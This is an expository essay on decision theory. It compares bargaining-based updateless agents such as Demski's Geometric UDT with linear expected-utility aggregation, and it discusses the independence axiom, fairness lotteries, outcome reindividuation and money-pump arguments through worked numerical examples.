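To carry out the bargain, the AI fills puppy-world entirely with rainbows and about 72% of rainbow-world with puppies. So if humans turn out to value puppies, they get a universe with no puppies. The puppy hypothesis's utility function counts this as offset by the many puppies the AI would have made if humans had valued rainbows, so utility under that hypothesis rises from 40 to 65. But if the AI is wrong that people who love puppies care about puppies in worlds that aren't actual, the bargain gives those people nothing, while the default would have given them 40.

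Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* uses the supporting-line argument to work backwards from a chosen outcome to how much each party counts. Here the line from (200, 0) to (100, 90) trades 100 units for 90, so the bargained policy maximizes a weighted sum with weights of 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies. Demski calls these weights the fair prior, as opposed to the honest one.

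Now suppose that rainbow-world could yield only 50 for the puppy hypothesis instead of 90. The default is still (100, 40), but each unit the rainbow hypothesis gains now takes only 0.5 from the puppy hypothesis, and the puppy hypothesis can gain at most 10 without the other losing. The product x × (10 − 0.5x) is largest at x = 10, so the bargain gives (110, 45). The supporting weights are now 1/3 and 2/3. The honest prior and the evidence haven't changed, but the fair prior gives the puppy hypothesis more weight because puppies have become harder to produce in one of the worlds.

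The fair prior can also stay the same when the honest prior changes. Suppose the agent in the original illustration thinks rainbows are four times as likely as puppies and uses the version with exponents. It then chooses about (144.4, 50), which is much better for the rainbow hypothesis than (127.8, 65). But both points lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier, so the supporting weights are still 9/19 and 10/19. On such a stretch, the weights depend only on the rate at which the agent can trade one hypothesis's utility for the other's.

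### Is the agent VNM-rational?

Demski argues from the complete class theorems that the chosen policy maximizes expected utility for some prior because it is Pareto-optimal. It does in both illustrations. But Demski also calls the proposal VNM-rational and says that Garrabrant's is not, which is harder to defend.

No fixed pair of weights fits both choices. With weights of 9/19 and 10/19, an agent facing the changed problem would choose (200, 0), leaving the puppy hypothesis below its default. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, an agent facing the original problem would choose (100, 90), and the rainbow hypothesis would gain nothing from the trade. A weighted sum makes a point in the middle of a straight line optimal only if its weights match the line's slope, and the lines in the two problems have different slopes.

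Even within a single problem, as on the straight frontiers discussed earlier, an agent that adds utilities using the supporting weights is indifferent between (200, 0), (127.8, 65), (100, 90) and every other point on the line, while Demski's rule prefers (127.8, 65) to the rest. A tie-breaker could make the adding agent choose (127.8, 65) in one problem. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show that, for two people, the choice rules that satisfy Myerson's conditions are weighted sums with egalitarian tie-breaking. But the weights in such a rule are the same in every problem, so it still can't make both of the choices above.

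The complete class theorems allow new weights for every menu, but Harsanyi's second premise requires a single ranking of all lotteries that satisfies independence. The bargained policy has the same utilities as a lottery that gives (200, 0) with about 28% probability and (100, 90) otherwise. The bargaining agent prefers this lottery to both (200, 0) and (100, 90). This violates independence, because an agent that satisfies independence and prefers the lottery to (100, 90) must also prefer (200, 0) to the lottery.

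If passing the complete class test were enough for VNM rationality, Garrabrant's agent would usually be VNM-rational too. Once the default is settled, Demski's rule is the same as Garrabrant's, with each hypothesis's utility measured from the default. The contrast between the two agents arises because Demski describes one by the policy it ends up with and the other by its whole ranking.

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) proposes a standard between these two. A bargaining rule counts as rational if, in every problem, it selects exactly the options that some agent satisfying the VNM axioms would most prefer. The agent can differ from problem to problem. Nash's rule fails even this standard because, like Garrabrant's, it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible outcomes.

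Peitler uses this standard and some other conditions to derive a different rule, a rescaled sum like Peitler and Schlag's but with each party's zero at the default instead of at its worst option. If we apply it to the puppies and rainbows and count only policies that leave neither hypothesis below its default, every point on the frontier from (100, 90) to about (155.6, 40) has the same total, so the rule accepts all of them. Its weights are in the ratio 9 to 10 here and 1 to 2 in the changed problem, the same as the weights that support Demski's choices. An agent can therefore let its weights depend on the problem without multiplying utilities, and it then satisfies the VNM axioms within each problem. The product conflicts with the axioms because it also requires one particular compromise.

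In *Comparing Utilities*, Demski lists the conditions from which Nash derived the product. The result must not depend on the scales of the utilities or the order of the parties, it must be Pareto-optimal, and it must not change when options the parties wouldn't choose anyway are removed. Demski says the last condition is needed to break choices from large menus down into comparisons of two options. As long as the default stays at (100, 40), this condition holds and the bargaining agent has a stable ranking that violates only independence. That ranking, by the product of gains, accounts for both of the choices above.

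But the default depends on what an updating agent could achieve. With the default at (100, 40), the agent prefers (120, 72) to (140, 54), because 20 × 32 is greater than 40 × 14. Suppose instead that puppy-world could yield only 10 for the puppy hypothesis, so that the default is (100, 10). Both policies are still available, since neither makes puppies there, but the agent now prefers (140, 54), because 40 × 44 is greater than 20 × 62.

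The agent could satisfy the VNM axioms by bargaining once, adopting the fair prior, and adding utilities weighted by that prior from then on. But it would need a tie-breaker to carry out the original bargain. And if it adopted a prior of 9/19 and 10/19 and later found that rainbow-world could yield only 50 for the puppy hypothesis, it would make rainbows everywhere, losing the guarantee that made the proposal attractive.

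### Planning before the problem is known

Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which of the two illustrations it will face, and gives each a probability of one half. If it plans to bargain separately in each, it can expect the average of (127.8, 65) and (110, 45), which is about (118.9, 55).

It can do better by bargaining over both problems at once, making puppies in the rainbow-world where they are worth 90 and using the other one mostly for rainbows. The product of gains is then largest with (100, 90) in the first problem and (160, 20) in the second, for an average of (130, 55). Compared with separate bargains, the rainbow hypothesis gains about 11 more and the puppy hypothesis loses nothing. For this to work, the puppy hypothesis must get only 20 in the second problem, which is below its default of 40 there.

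Myerson's linearity condition rules out this kind of mismatch. According to Peitler, a later version of the condition requires that if one plans for each problem one might face, the average result must be the solution to the average problem. A sum with fixed weights satisfies this condition, but Nash's rule violates it, as in the numerical example.

A defender of Geometric UDT can reply that an updateless agent wouldn't bargain separately over each problem. It chooses one policy for everything that might happen, so it faces a single menu and needs only one set of weights. In the combined plan, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3 in both problems, so nobody would observe the agent using different weights for different decisions.

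Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain why this is hard to put into practice. In their example, Jenny is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to local homeless people. The utilitarian theory cares much more about the donation, and commonsense morality cares much more about the killing:

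| Utility for (utilitarianism, commonsense morality) | Kill one | Let two die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donate to reducing extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Donate to homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats these as two separate bargains, she tosses a fair coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she treats them as one, she lets the two die and donates to reducing extinction risk, and the value is 9 under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that the larger model is more fundamental, but nobody can use a model of every decision they might face. A practical theory has to recommend much the same choices whether decisions are considered separately or together. Under a fixed weighted sum, Jenny can make the two choices separately as long as neither affects the value of the other.

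*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* tentatively concluded, in its 2019 draft, that bargaining was inferior to at least one form of maximizing expected value. The abstract of the published version calls the question open.

### True values that nobody knows

The main objection in the comments on Demski's post is that the honest prior gets the second puppies problem right. If both hypotheses give equal weight to all worlds, it doesn't matter which world is actual, so there is no point in finding out. Rainbows are easier to make, so the AI should make rainbows. The commenter suspected that making rainbows everywhere looks wrong only because it doesn't fit real people, who want the AI to follow a good process for working out what they value. A well-built AI would do that instead of averaging over possible answers.

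Demski replied by distinguishing two meanings of "50% rainbows and 50% puppies". If this is the best description of what we want, Demski agrees that the AI should make rainbows. If it describes our uncertainty about true values that we haven't yet worked out, it is best for us to maximize the true values, whichever they are, and Geometric UDT comes close to this when value learning works well. The commenter asked whether assuming that both hypotheses are nosy brings us back to the first case. Demski answered that they disagree about whether to maximize our own estimate of expected utility even when we know of an option that is "better according to your true values, whatever they are".

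Whether the bargained policy is better on both hypotheses depends on what it is compared with. In the illustration with gains from trade, it is better than the default on both, 127.8 against 100 and 65 against 40. But the commenter's alternative was to make rainbows everywhere, which is worth 200 if rainbows are our true value, and no policy can beat that on both hypotheses. In Demski's own example, the bargained policy is the same as the default, so it is no better on either hypothesis.

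The bargain is closer to insurance. Demski rightly calls rainbows everywhere an avoidable catastrophe if we turn out to love puppies. In Demski's example, the odds are even, and avoiding it loses 100 if we love rainbows and gains 90 if we love puppies. Someone might still want the insurance, perhaps because they don't trust the odds. Demski mentions uncertainty too deep for probabilities as a possible justification, but says it isn't the argument being made. Without some such justification, the objection stands for anyone who accepts both the even odds and the comparison of 100 with 90.

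### Open-minded updatelessness

Demski set out to formalize an idea motivated by distrust of the prior. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of everything relevant. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If the other driver can predict the agent perfectly, the agent does best to commit to never swerving, since the other driver will foresee this and swerve. But some drivers might be crazy and never swerve. If a crash loses the agent 10 units of utility and swerving loses it 1, the commitment is worthwhile only if the probability of a crazy driver is below 10%.

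Suppose an agent makes the commitment without ever having thought of crazy drivers, and the possibility occurs to it only when it sees the other car coming straight at it. A closed-minded agent sticks to its plan, while an open-minded one asks what probability it should have given to crazy drivers and follows the policy that would have been best from the start, given that probability. It still doesn't update on the oncoming car. A sane opponent can exploit this by driving straight on to make the agent think of crazy drivers, but Macé and colleagues think that risk is worth accepting.

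They left open whether agents should be open-minded about their values as well. Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* bases its argument on uncertainty about which prior is correct. Suppose we have narrowed down the human prior to two candidates, and a superintelligent AI could work out which is ours. If acting on a half-and-half mixture would be a catastrophe according to the correct prior, we would want the AI to learn which one it is. The puppies and rainbows example has the same structure, and Demski thinks uncertainty about values reduces to uncertainty about the correct prior.

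However, an open-minded agent revises its prior because it has thought of something new, or perhaps, as one of the originators of the idea commented on Demski's essay, because it has reflected on how to set priors. The bargained prior changes for a different kind of reason. In the illustration, the fair prior moved from 9/19 to 1/3 because puppies had become harder to make, which is no reason to think the rainbow hypothesis was less plausible all along.

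The 2024 essay also applies bargaining to counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega comes back five times, always relying on the same coin toss, and the agent starts with $500. Each payment of $100 on tails earns $10,000 on heads. An agent that maximizes the sum of its final wealth in the two branches pays every time, ending with $0 on tails and $50,500 on heads. An agent that maximizes the product pays only twice, ending with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads. Demski likes the idea that the willingness to help an unreal world should run out eventually.

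That calculation takes $0 as the default in both branches. Under the 2025 proposal, the default is what an updating agent would do, which is to refuse and keep the $500. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying can only lower the tails hypothesis's utility, so Geometric UDT never pays Omega. Demski had noticed in 2024 that the tails branch can get nothing from the heads branch in return, and imagined the payment as part of a larger deal. If the coin toss instead falls within a single hypothesis, the agent takes an ordinary expectation over it and pays every time.

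The essay's other example is Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone who follows an updating agent's policy on Earth. An updateless agent that gives Lizard World a large enough probability will refuse to pay Omega on Earth so that it gets the lizards' reward. Demski hoped that a fair bargain would give little to such a greedy hypothesis. But if the updating agent's policy is the default, the Lizard World hypothesis gets the full reward without any bargaining, and loses it if the agent pays Omega. Unless the other hypotheses can offer it something else, it can veto the payment, however improbable Lizard World is. An ordinary updateless agent that gave Lizard World a probability of one in a million, by contrast, would refuse a single request from Omega only if the lizards' reward were worth at least about $5 billion.

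## The case for keeping every premise

An agent that adds up the utilities of its parts keeps all of Harsanyi's premises. But it has to explain why it accepts independence, the premise used to turn a list of expected utilities into a sum, when Alice and Bob seem to violate it for a good reason.

### Ranking complete plans

Fallenstein (2012), in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, starts from much the same picture as updateless decision theory. A perfect reasoner could write down in advance what to do in every situation it might meet, so its only choice would be which complete lookup table to follow. Fallenstein asks what properties a ranking of these tables must have for the reasoner to steer the future in a consistent direction.

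The argument depends on a precise meaning of "outcome". An outcome is a complete description of the world, past, present and future, minus everything that makes no difference to the agent's ultimate values. The agent may care about anything, including how someone made a decision, as long as the outcome records it. Fallenstein requires the agent to be indifferent between two plans if each outcome is as likely under one as under the other, because the plans don't differ in anything the agent cares about.

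The argument for independence uses a simple bet. Omega will toss a fair coin on Saturday and wants the agent's guess now. A correct guess of heads wins $10,000, a correct guess of tails wins $100, and a wrong guess wins $1. There is also a 3% chance that Omega has been called away, in which case the game is off and the agent will probably get a science fiction book instead. Heads is the better guess if Omega is around, and the guess makes no difference if Omega is away. The guess also doesn't affect whether Omega is away. So the agent should guess heads, whatever the book is worth.

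Fallenstein compares this with a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a hypothesis more likely and the other would leave it as likely as before, one should already consider the hypothesis more likely. Similarly, if one piece of news would make a plan look better and the opposite news would make it look no worse, one should already think better of the plan.

Fallenstein defends continuity differently, on practical grounds. An agent that refused to accept any chance of infinite torture in order to save lives could still act consistently. But in practice it would put all its effort into preventing torture and none into saving lives, so Fallenstein thinks one may as well accept the axiom.

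For Alice and Bob, both plans lead to California if the offer comes through, so the choice of fallback matters only if it falls through. They can accept this and still choose Atlanta, but they must deny that a failed offer leaves them in the same position as if there had never been a job. In Fallenstein's terms, they must say that "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California" is a different outcome from plain "Atlanta". If they don't care about any difference between the two, they have to obey independence.

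*On The Independence Axiom* objects that a planner faces the whole distribution at once, so a shared component can matter. Someone with a large safety net can safely take more risk with the rest. This is true if the safety net is still there when the gamble fails. But the shared component in the axiom occurs instead of the gamble, as in the essay's argument about growth, so it can't cushion the gamble's losses.

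### Only one result happens

That reply relies on the fact that a coin toss can have only one result. Epstein and Segal trace this point to Paul Samuelson's 1952 discussion of independence. Their contrast between lotteries and bundles of goods also relies on it.

Bob therefore gets nothing from the life in California that he doesn't lead. Garrabrant defends the move to Atlanta by saying that Bob's preferences are especially well satisfied in other possible worlds, so he can take a loss in this one. One reader answered that in the actual world, Bob would still be happier in Boston.

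Possible worlds exclude each other, as the outcomes of a coin flip do. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and an agent that multiplies utilities across them is choosing between two policies, with utilities (8, 2) and (3, 5) in worlds 1 and 2. It prefers the first, 16 to 15. Now suppose a fair coin will decide whether the agent carries out the policy it chooses or a third one with utilities (10, 0). The expected utilities become (9, 1) and (6.5, 2.5), so the agent now prefers the second policy, 16.25 to 9. It has switched to make up for the chance that the coin selects the third policy, which yields nothing in world 2. But if world 2 is actual and the coin selects the third policy, the agent never carries out the policy it switched to, so the switch makes no difference. If the coin selects the agent's chosen policy instead, there is no loss to make up for.

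The exclusivity of worlds suggests that a trade-off between two of them shouldn't depend on how well things go in a third. Adding utilities meets this condition, but so does multiplying them, as long as they are all positive. If the third world gets z, an agent who multiplies and must choose between (6, 3) and (4, 4) for the first two compares 18z with 16z, so it always chooses (6, 3). The sum of pairwise products, which Epstein and Segal's theorem allows for three worlds, fails the condition. It ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1) by 16 to 9 if the third world gets 0, but (9, 1) above (4, 4) by 109 to 96 if the third world gets 10. So an agent could accept that worlds exclude each other and still add up the logarithms of the worlds' expected utilities, which is equivalent to multiplying them. The linear view rules this out only if the two outcomes of the agent's own coin flip also exclude each other.

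Taken too far, the argument would imply that an updateless agent should stop being updateless. When the coin lands tails and Omega asks for $100, the $10,000 on heads doesn't help anyone in the tails world either. A linear updateless agent pays because it judges the plan from its prior, which rules out neither world. It can therefore claim only that a gain in one world counts for the same amount however the others fare, not that other worlds are irrelevant.

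### Compromises and preferences

A commenter on Garrabrant's essay argues that a couple has no preferences, only a way to settle disputes, but still accepts the product of utilities as a useful rule. Groups often have good reasons to use a rule that would be irrational as a preference, because their members have private information or incentives to lie, or because a better rule would be too hard to compute. The commenter would call such rules mechanisms or institutions and keep their existing names, such as Nash bargaining, so that nobody mistakes them for a rival theory of rationality.

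Garrabrant can ask why an agent should want preferences in the commenter's sense. The commenter's reasons for using such rules among people also mostly don't apply to possible worlds. Alice might exaggerate how much she likes Atlanta, and Bob might leave if he always lost. Possible worlds can't do either, because the agent's designer assigns their rankings and doesn't need their consent. Dai's paperclip and staple AIs can refuse to merge, so they need a procedure both will accept, but a coin toss before the merger is enough.

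### Fair chances

The standard fairness argument against independence is Diamond's 1967 objection that people with equal claims to an indivisible good should each get a chance at it. In a version that Machina discussed in 1989, a parent has one indivisible gift for two children. One can answer that exactly one child gets the gift whether or not the parent tosses a coin.

Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that even a slight concern for fairness can conflict with independence. Suppose a woman is dividing money between herself and a stranger, and she likes $8 for herself and $5 for him at least as much as $7 each. Now suppose her choice takes effect only if a fair coin lands tails, and on heads she gets $1,000 and he gets nothing. She now strictly prefers $7 each, because he does so badly on heads. A geometric rule applied to expected amounts,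 with three quarters of the weight on hers, gives the same preferences. It favours (8, 5) over (7, 7) by 7.11 to 7 without the coin, and (7, 7) over (8, 5) by about 145 to 134 with it.

Fudenberg and Levine's condition for ex ante fairness requires only one reversal like this, and independence forbids all of them, so the proof that no preferences satisfy both takes only a line. The theorem gives no reason to reject independence to someone who thinks the woman is making a mistake, but it rules out keeping independence while caring slightly about fair chances. Five leading economic models of fairness, all designed for choices without risk, fail the fairness condition if one extends them to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

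Some reasons for holding lotteries also don't conflict with independence. Epstein and Segal recall the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. He called this the fairest method and said nothing else could guard against "partiality and oppression". A society that adds utilities can accept the second reason, because corrupt decisions have bad results. Only the first reason, that people with equal rights should have equal chances, requires more than good results.

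Harsanyi replied to Diamond in a 1975 paper subtitled "Do Welfare Economists Have a Special Exemption from Bayesian Rationality?" He advised anyone who found the sum of utilities not egalitarian enough to give up Pareto instead of independence. He also argued there that nature already provides lotteries. On that view, the army needs no draw to choose between two people who differ only in eye colour. Drafting the one with green eyes seems arbitrary, but before they were born, either could have had green eyes.

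Epstein and Segal reply, as they did for genes, that a society with such a rule that keeps to its plans won't be indifferent later about whom to draft, so it needs no second lottery. Their objection about reshuffling genes can also be made about organs. If surgeons could swap organs without risk or cost, a society that adds utilities would be indifferent between leaving someone with a failed organ and forcing a randomly chosen person to swap. A defender of adding utilities could reply that people object to the force, which the example leaves out of the outcomes.

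### Putting the coin into the outcome

Fallenstein gives a similar reply using the example of a parent who has an old car to give to one of two children. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the parent asks the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them was better behaved, and considers both answers equally likely. A parent who wants to be fair may well think this is worse than a coin toss. But both methods give each child a 50% chance, so the parent must care about something besides the chances. If the parent cares about how the decision is made, the outcome can include that. "The younger child got the car after a coin toss" is then a different outcome from "the younger child got the car because the teacher said so", and the parent can prefer the coin toss without violating independence.

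The example is also a problem for the geometric rule. Each child has the same expected utility whether the parent tosses a coin or asks the teacher, so a parent who multiplies expected utilities is indifferent between the two methods. The rule explains why the parent doesn't simply pick a child, but not why the parent prefers tossing a coin to asking the teacher.

Karni's *Social welfare functions and fairness* (1996) builds this reply into Harsanyi's framework by making the fairness of the procedure part of the social state. The resulting rule is of Harsanyi's type but avoids Diamond's criticism. It reflects how the members of society think about procedural fairness, so if none of them cares about procedures, the rule provides no independent reason to toss coins.

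Rewriting outcomes can also deal with the Allais paradox. *On The Independence Axiom* defends the usual choices partly on the ground that someone who gambles and gets nothing knows they could have had a sure million. Let €0 have a utility of 0, €1 million 0.9 and €5 million 1. A 10% chance of €5 million is then better than an 11% chance of €1 million, 0.1 to 0.099. Suppose that getting nothing after turning down a sure million has a utility of −0.2. The gamble in the first pair is then worth

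0.89 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × (−0.2) = 0.899,

which is slightly less than the 0.9 from taking the million. Both popular choices now maximize the same expected utility.

Another commenter on Garrabrant's essay tried this with Alice and Bob, and proposed a single utility function for the couple that depends on whether Bob gets the offer:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
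| Bob gets the offer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob doesn't get the offer | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The table is wrong as written. Its values make California the best place to be without an offer, even though there is no longer a job there, and make Atlanta and Boston equally good. The commenter probably meant to put the 0.3 under Atlanta, since that was Alice's utility for Atlanta earlier in the same comment. With that change, California with Atlanta as the fallback is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, compared with 0.8 if the fallback is Boston.

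The corrected table is still wrong about the case where there was never a job. Bob has no offer in that case either, so the table implies that the couple would choose Atlanta, when they would choose Boston. The outcomes must therefore distinguish an offer that fell through from one that was never possible. If the couple multiply expected utilities, the outcomes must also include the chance of an offer. With the utilities used earlier for this example, Atlanta is the better fallback only if that chance was above 20%. If the chance was 10% and no offer came, they would move to Boston.

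Fallenstein doubts that anyone should want this. Nobody can steer towards a child having had a 50% chance of getting the car, because that chance is not a feature of the world. The parent's belief in the chance is one, and Alice and Bob could likewise care about how confident they once were, but it would be odd for them to choose a home for the rest of their lives on that basis.

Including a promise in the outcome would explain why the couple keep to their plan, but not why they made it. If they have agreed on Atlanta, moving to Boston would upset Alice, and "Boston with Alice upset" is worse than Boston. A promise also can't explain their choice in Garrabrant's extension of the story, where they never discussed a fallback and still choose Atlanta when the offer disappears.

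### When may two outcomes count as different?

If outcomes can include anything, independence no longer rules anything out. We can label each outcome with the lottery that produced it, so that "Atlanta from lottery p" and "Atlanta from lottery q" are different outcomes, and give every outcome labelled p a utility of G(p), the geometric mean of the parts' expected utilities in p. The expected utility of p is then G(p), so Garrabrant's agent maximizes expected utility while making the same choices as before. The same method works for any ranking a numerical score can represent.

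John Broome raised this problem in 1991 in connection with transitivity. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. The cycle disappears if "staying at home as a coward" is a separate outcome. But Filipović's Herb, whose only aim is to make money on shares, also has cyclical preferences, among Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, because he hates certain pairings. Splitting "Fiat" into separate outcomes according to what else was on offer removes his cycle just as easily.

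Broome's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may be such a difference, but the mere fact that Volkswagen was also on offer is not. This keeps the axioms from becoming empty, but it requires judgements about what it is rational to care about, which the axioms don't supply.

By this standard, Alice and Bob need a good reason to value Atlanta differently after the offer falls through. If having had the chance comforts Bob, that would be a good reason. But losing the job is at least as likely to disappoint him, which would be a reason to choose Boston. One of Garrabrant's readers thought it natural to do more for whichever partner has had the worse luck. If the couple's feelings are the same either way and only the probability was different, Broome's condition doesn't obviously allow them to value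 Atlanta differently.

Filipović thinks the condition is circular. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly about having refused to climb one. To know whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome, we have to know whether it changes the value of staying at home. But to know that, we have to know whether Maurice is justified in treating the outcomes as different. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes so finely and accept that requirements of rationality hold in some domains and not in others.

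Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, is less worried. Mamou takes decision theory to start from a description that already contains everything relevant to the agent, and not to address whether the agent ought to find those things relevant. Fallenstein similarly allows an agent to care about anything, but adds that the agent doesn't care about a lot of things. The axioms then constrain an agent that is honest about what matters to it. An updateless agent whose utility function depends only on dollars can't appeal to its past hopes to justify choices that violate independence. Adding those hopes to the description afterwards, just to make the choices fit, describes a different agent.

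### Persons, worlds and hypotheses

Because two children exist at the same time, one can ask why the other got the car, and a parent who tossed a coin has an answer. One of Fallenstein's readers contrasts this with a parent collecting shells on a beach, who has room for one more and finds two equally good ones. The parent has no reason to toss a coin, because neither shell will wonder why it was left behind.

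Possible worlds contain people, but they resemble the shells in one respect. If the agent bets on world 1 and world 2 turns out to be actual, the people in world 2 may complain that they lost, but not that anyone gained at their expense, because the people who would have gained don't exist. Karni's way of accommodating fairness doesn't support a coin toss here either, unless the agent's utility function values coin tosses.

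Harsanyi's point about nature's lottery is also stronger for worlds than for people. In the earlier two-box problem, chance or whatever else determined the prize's location has already settled which world is actual. The geometric agent's coin is a second lottery, independent of the first, and its only effect on the chance of winning the prize is to lower it.

So one could accept Filipović's suggestion and apply independence to worlds but not to people. An agent that helps a family decide where to live might then add across possible worlds to get each family member's expected utility, and multiply those expected utilities together.

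This division depends on only one world being actual. If all the worlds exist, as they might if each is a running program, their inhabitants are as real as the two children, although they never meet. The same is true of the two sleeping copies in Dai's vaccine example. We can then no longer argue from exclusivity that a gain in one place is irrelevant to how we should treat people in another, and Diamond's objection applies again. How strong it is would depend on whether fairness matters between people who can never know of each other.

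Hypotheses about one's own values are harder to classify. Like possible worlds, Demski's two hypotheses exclude each other, since at most one is right. If humans turn out to love puppies and the AI has filled the universe with rainbows, their loss has not benefited any rainbow-loving humans. They can still complain that the AI could see what they wanted and ignored it. But an AI that learned their values and then maximized ordinary expected utility would meet that objection, so it gives no reason to multiply utilities across hypotheses.

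The linear agent has a different problem with such hypotheses. If it has the same utility function in every world, it can compare a dollar in one with a dollar in another. To compare rainbows under one hypothesis with puppies under another, it needs an exchange rate, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide. In Demski's second problem, the linear agent makes rainbows everywhere only because the example assigns 100 to a universe of rainbows and 90 to one of puppies. If the 90 were 110, it would make puppies everywhere. Independence is as plausible here as it is for worlds, but it implies only that the agent should add utilities, not what weights it should use.

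The case for linear aggregation is strongest for an agent that has a single utility function and believes that only one world is actual. Such an agent can satisfy independence without redescribing any outcomes, and nobody has a claim to the chances it would hand out by tossing a coin. The case is weakest when people have equal claims to something they can't share. Defenders of linear aggregation then have to count fairness as part of the outcomes, and Broome's condition requires them to decide first which kinds of fairness are worth caring about.

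## Whether an agent without independence can be exploited

The best-known argument for independence is that a trader can take money from anyone who violates it. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Each trade looks good to the victim when it is offered, but together they leave the victim worse off than if it had refused them all.

Alice and Bob seem easy to exploit. They plan on Atlanta if Bob doesn't get the job in California, although they would choose Boston if there had never been a job. In the obvious attack, which Garrabrant describes, a trader waits until the offer falls through, then offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. They pay because they prefer Boston when only the two cities are left, although they could have made Boston their fallback at the start for free.

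A greedier trader charges the couple twice, in a sequence that *On The Independence Axiom* describes in general terms. Suppose they start with Boston as their fallback. With the utilities used earlier, Bob's expected utility is 0.96 and Alice's is 0.30, so the product is 0.288.

1. The trader offers to make Atlanta the fallback, for a fee that lowers each of their utilities by 0.03. That would leave them with 0.81 and 0.37, for a product of 0.30, so they accept.
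2. The offer falls through. Atlanta, after the fee, is worth 0.17 to Bob and 0.77 to Alice, for a product of 0.13.
3. The trader offers Boston again for another 0.05 each. That would leave them with 0.72 and 0.22, for a product of 0.16, so they accept.

They now have the fallback they started with, minus 0.08 each. If the offer had come through, they would have lost 0.03 each on a fallback they never used.

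Foresight doesn't protect these agents from exploitation. Ihor's essay at first claimed that it would, because "sophisticated" choosers predict what they will do later and plan around it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Ihor accepted the correction in a footnote.

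*The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* constructs a pump that works on sophisticated choosers. In Alice and Bob's case, the trader could be a lawyer selling a contract that binds them to Atlanta if the offer fails, again for 0.03 each. The couple foresee that without the contract they would choose Boston, which makes their prospects worth 0.288. With the contract, their prospects are worth 0.30, so they sign. But they could have had Atlanta as a fallback without paying, by going there if the offer failed.

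### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond derived independence from a similar conflict in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). He modelled decisions as trees, in which the agent chooses at some branching points and chance or an unknown state of the world decides at others. His theorem relies on two conditions:

- Dynamic consistency: the agent carries out the plan it made before the uncertainty was resolved.
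- Consequentialism: at every point, the agent's choice depends only on what is still possible. (The word means something else in ethics.)

An agent that satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency must also satisfy independence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B on their own, but prefers a gamble between B and C to the same gamble between A and C. Suppose it faces a decision tree where chance either delivers C or lets it choose between A and B. If it gets to choose, consequentialism requires it to take A, because C is no longer possible, but dynamic consistency requires it to take B, because that was the plan it preferred beforehand. The agent must therefore violate one of the two conditions.

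This tree rules out only outright reversals like Alice and Bob's. An agent could also prefer A to B but be indifferent between the two gambles. *The Sequential Dominance Argument* covers this case by making A slightly worse. The agent still prefers the worsened A to B, but it now prefers the gamble with B to the gamble with the worsened A, which is an outright reversal. This step needs further assumptions, including transitivity and a form of continuity. The paper also uses a larger tree to argue against the popular choices in the Allais paradox. A coin toss decides which of the two Allais choices the agent faces, and the trader makes each popular option slightly worse. An agent that would still take the popular option in either choice follows a plan whose every outcome is worse than an equally likely outcome of another available plan.

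In later work, Hammond again arrived at independence, this time from a requirement to avoid consequences that the agent could predict it would regret.

### Refusing the trade

Since the theorem needs both conditions, an agent can give up consequentialism and still keep to its plans, as Garrabrant's couple do. When the trader offers Boston for a penny, they still compare complete policies, including the worlds where Bob got the job. They refuse because "California, otherwise Atlanta" is worth 0.336, while "California, otherwise Boston" is worth 0.288 even before they pay the penny. They don't need the lawyer, because they will go to Atlanta without a contract.

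Edward McClennen defended similar behaviour, which he called resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser surveys the whole decision tree, picks the best plan and carries it out without reconsidering. An updateless agent doesn't need to have made a plan, as in Garrabrant's version of the story where the couple never discussed a fallback. One of Ihor's readers disliked resolute choice because it depends on a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy, and few real agents come into existence at the start of the problem they face. An updateless agent needs no such moment because it always evaluates strategies using its prior.

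Independence, by contrast, is no protection against the lawyer once predictors are involved. Consider an agent that adds utilities but updates on what it sees. In counterfactual mugging, it knows before the toss that it will refuse to pay Omega on tails. Being disposed to pay is worth $4,950, so it would give the lawyer almost that much for a contract forcing it to pay. An updateless agent gets the same benefit for free. (This doesn't contradict Hammond, because in his trees, nothing that happens on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another.)

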